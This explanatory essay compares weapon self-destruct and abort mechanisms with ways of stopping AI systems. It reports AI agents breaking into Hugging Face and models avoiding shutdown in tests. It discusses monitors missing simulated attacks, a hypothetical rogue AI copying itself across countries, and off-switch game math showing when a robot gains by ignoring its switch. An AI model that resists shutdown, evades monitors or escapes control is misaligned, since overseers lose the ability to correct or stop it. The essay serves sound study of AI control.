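A 1996 protocol on landmines sets numerical limits based on the same idea. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A battery that the mine needs in order to work is a good back-up, because it runs flat without any mechanism having to trigger it.

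Operators can control some other weapons in flight. The Switchblade is a small American loitering munition, a drone that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it. The operator watches video from its nose and can call off the attack shortly before impact. Newer versions of the Tomahawk, a conventional cruise missile, have a two-way satellite link that lets commanders change the target in flight. The Navy probably wanted the link mainly to hit moving targets, but it also lets commanders change their minds after launch. If an enemy jams the link, the Navy may waste a missile, a much smaller loss than the failure of a nuclear deterrent.

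A weapon with a radio link needs a rule for what to do when the link breaks. It can crash somewhere harmless, return, or continue to the last target it received. Heavy jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a reason to build drones that finish the attack on their own, and nobody can call those drones off.

### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they may exercise that judgment before they activate the weapon, so the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

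The directive requires designers to limit where and for how long a weapon can attack, in line with its commander's intent. If the weapon can't complete the attack within those limits, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The directive repeats the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, including that AI should be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

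None of this lets an operator stop every weapon at every moment. The directive uses a separate term, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons that let a person end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, so it allows for others that don't. It classes a fire-and-forget missile as only semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target, and doesn't require an abort link. The break-off rule also works only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. If a weapon misidentifies a bus as a tank within the permitted area and time, the rule doesn't stop it, because it hasn't crossed any limit it can measure.

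The 2012 version said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but it lists jamming and lost links among the failures whose probability and consequences designers should reduce to acceptable levels. It also does not cover mines or the kind of weapon most like a runaway AI agent, autonomous tools for attacking computer networks.

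On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risk to American and allied troops if a quick revision reduced testing or restricted commanders' judgement. A Senate committee approved its own, firmer rules for autonomous weapons, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their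 passage through Congress as uncertain.

Military doctrine is moving towards AI that acts under human monitoring. The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The manual states that humans currently initiate each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the manual's chapter is about the future.

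The Pentagon may not be monitoring all of its AI closely. In October, Congress's audit office published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three of them didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor their project after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

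The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, but only by the government. It defines control as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model would therefore have to persuade the military to switch it off.

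### Pausing one agent

A civilian AI company has more freedom to build an off switch, and the easiest thing to stop is a single agent, a model that uses software and websites on its own to carry out a task. OpenAI changed its procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that a second AI system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants to automate the shutdown in severe cases.

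The rule resembles the one for bombers on alert, in that the agent stops if responders are confused or run out of time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which would have left plenty of time to respond. That test used one incident the company already understood, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next one.

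Figures from Anthropic give a better idea of what a monitor misses. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company tried its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight every time and missed 20 every time, which leaves 12 that it caught only sometimes. The overall rate must therefore lie between

(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23%

and

(8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%.

A misbehaving agent may not be caught even if it tries repeatedly, because half of the attack designs got past the monitor on all ten tries. If the monitor had an independent chance of, say, 35% of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 99% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several further weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

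Companies can afford a monitor that gives many false alarms, because a needless pause costs so little. Suppose that missing a real incident does 1,000 times as much harm as pausing an innocent agent. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the alarm is real, p, satisfies

1,000 × p > 1 − p,

or roughly p > 0.001. An alarm with a 1% chance of being right is a terrible reason to fire missiles and a good reason to pause an agent. The weak point is the responders, who may dismiss the hundredth alarm without looking because the first 99 were false.

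An operator can also leave the agent running but take away the access it needs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent uses to reach other systems. The company promises that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product has on record. If an agent has copied a password or opened an account elsewhere, someone has to find it before it can be blocked.

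### Servers and chips

Shutting down a whole model takes more people. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's 2023 boardroom dispute, considers how GPT-4, then the company's leading model, could have been shut down. Engineers would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several separate services for software developers, spread over data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, and both companies probably also had experimental copies that nobody had fully catalogued.

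Unlike a destroyed missile, an AI system that has been shut down can be restarted, so someone has to keep it switched off. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive messages. A week later, staff testing it accidentally put it back online.

The essay's greater concern is whether anyone would press the shutdown button. The harm from a shutdown is certain and falls on people the decision-maker knows, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, so waiting for a little more evidence always looks reasonable. The mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone out only the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005, and more than 70,000 people couldn't leave in time. The essay's main example is weaker. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors.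 The board had given no convincing reason, so the episode may show only that people resist a shutdown nobody has explained to them.

*Second Thoughts* would give the decision to an independent body, modelled on the range safety officer at a rocket launch. That officer follows limits set in advance, but nobody has drawn up such limits for AI. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies to escalating warnings. They recommend written escalation procedures and regular drills. Drills would at least show how long it takes to shut a system down and which copies of it people forget.

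Governments could try to stop AI systems by controlling the chips they run on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist but would need stronger protection against determined attempts to bypass it. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to agree to build the technology into all of the most advanced ones. Chips already in use without it would keep running.

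Designers of such a chip would face the same choice the Air Force faced with its bombers. They could let the chip run until it receives an order to stop, but then anyone who blocks the order keeps it running. Or they could give it a licence that expires, like the battery in a landmine, so that the chip stops unless somebody renews the licence. With 30-day licences, a dangerous system could keep running for up to 30 days after regulators decide not to renew. Daily licences would cut the wait to at most a day, but then a fault that kept the licensing office offline for a day could shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the chips.

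The table gives rough estimates for each of these methods. The times start when somebody has decided to act.

| Method | Who can act | How fast | What people lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause one agent | The company running it | Seconds to minutes | One task |
| Revoke its access | That company and the services it uses | Minutes, for known credentials | Every task that shares the credentials |
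| Shut down a model's servers | The developer and its cloud providers | Minutes to hours, for known copies | The service, for all its users |
| Close data centres in one country | The national government | Hours or days, if it has prepared | Much of that country's online services |
| Let chip licences lapse | The governments that control licensing | Up to the length of a licence | Everything that runs on those chips |
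| Agree a treaty limiting computing power | Several governments | Years to negotiate | Some of AI's benefits, and perhaps a lead over rivals |

### When copies have spread around the world

If an AI system has copied itself onto machines in many countries, no single company or government can turn it off. Vermeer examined three extreme responses to that problem, which he chose because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his results don't mean local measures would fail.

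The fastest part of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space can create fields of up to 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and the same wire would then pick up only 50 volts. Data centres may well have that kind of protection. The field is near its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take

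15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The pulses would have to come one after another, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover in between. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike. The pulses might also wreck the power grids and computers that people needed to fight the AI system, while the system restored itself from shielded back-ups. Vermeer doubts that this is workable and points out that people who know where the system is running can simply cut the power there.

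Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has no single off switch. One method is to persuade or force the largest network operators to withdraw the routes they advertise to each other. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes.

A second method is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the 12 sets of servers and organisations in allied countries run the rest, so this is politically easier. However, other machines keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.

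Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any of these methods would only contain the system. People would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet to coordinate the search.

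Vermeer's last option is to attack the rogue system with other software. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, though nobody has built them. A hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take over machines one by one.

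The vermin, which don't exist yet, should have their own kill switch so that people can remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue system might find and use it. The Air Force earlier raised the same objection to destruct codes.

He concludes that existing tools would probably not work against a system that has already spread, which makes prevention and advance planning much more valuable. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue against fatalism because even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. People would still need to find a way to exploit those limits in time.

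### Why a system might avoid its off switch

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a fear of death, because it can't complete its task once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it were clever enough, it would disable its off switch so that nobody could stop it from fetching the coffee. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* explains that this undermines any plan to watch for dangerous abilities and then shut the system down, because by the time people see the ability, the system may be able to prevent the shutdown. In some controlled tests, language models have acted to avoid being switched off.

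In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues looked for a way to give a machine a reason to let people keep control of its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that can act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but only the person knows for certain what that is. The robot therefore benefits from waiting, because the person's choice shows whether the action is good.

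Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes a mistake would allow the good actions and block the bad ones, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones get through:

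0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth 6 − 10e, where e is the probability that the person is wrong, and acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 if the person is wrong one time in ten, but only 1 if the person is wrong half the time, in which case the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The 0.4 is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it defers only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting. If it became 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5% of the time.

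Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, therefore objected that the robot's willingness to defer disappears as it learns. This is harmful mainly when the robot's confidence is unjustified. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a robot with mistaken assumptions about what people want may ignore a shutdown command it ought to obey. In the example, suppose the robot is 95% sure its action is good when the true probability is still 60%, and the person is wrong one time in ten. The robot calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring.

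Even a careful person can make mistakes if the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Andrew Garber and colleagues including Russell, found that a robot in this situation may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

Conitzer adds that people may see the danger and keep the system running anyway because it is profitable. In the example, if a supervisor allows every good action but also a fraction e of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 4e to the robot. This is never less than the 2 it would get by acting without asking, so it gains nothing by bypassing the supervisor. But as e approaches 1, the supervisor approves almost everything, and the switch stops almost no bad actions.

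His own proposal is for developers to give the AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal. They would keep it in a virtual enclosure with an off switch just outside. A system able to break out would press the switch; otherwise it would do its work. For example, developers could set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, in case it gains free access to the web.

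Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might do something destructive to make sure it stays off, or first start other AI systems to help. If it did shut itself down, the developers might build a stronger enclosure and try again, until the enclosure was too strong to work as a warning. Training might also fail to give the system the intended goal. He presents the idea as an addition to other precautions, which makes it easier to defend.

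### Who can send the stop command

A stop command for AI must work quickly and be useless to a thief, which is the nuclear always/never dilemma applied to stopping. Suppose three people hold keys to a shutdown. Each can be reached in an emergency 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of losing their key to an intruder.

| Keys needed | Shutdown possible when needed | Intruder can trigger it |
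| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

One key is enough to pause a single AI agent, because its owner can restart it. Requiring two keys seems much better for shutting down a service that hospitals depend on. The US government could never vary its precautions this way for a destruct link, because every missile the link covers is a nuclear weapon. A company can also test the shutdown on the real system when few people are using it, whereas nobody would test a destruct device on an armed missile in flight.

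General Power's objection to destruct codes applies most strongly where armed forces depend on AI. An enemy who controlled the off switch for a country's air defences would use it on the first day of a war. The June memorandum's ban on outside control is a sensible response to that fear, but it also means that nobody else can stop the system if the military's own judgement fails.

Chip licences could create this fear between countries. If one government could stop another's AI systems by withholding renewals, it would be tempted to do so at the start of a crisis, and the other would be tempted to attack before its licences ran out. Each would also have a reason to remove the mechanism in secret. Negotiators could reduce the danger by licensing only the large clusters that train new models and exempting the computers that run weapons. Similarly, a destruct link fitted only to ICBMs would leave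 submarine-launched missiles out of an enemy's reach. However, the exempt computers would then have no outside check.

A country that destroys its own stray missile loses only that missile, but a company or country that pauses its most advanced AI system may lose its lead. If its rivals carry on, the pause may also do very little to reduce the danger. Each side would find it easier to stop if it could confirm that the other had stopped too. Satellites and power meters can help show whether a large data centre is running, but a few copies of a finished model on ordinary servers would be very hard to find.
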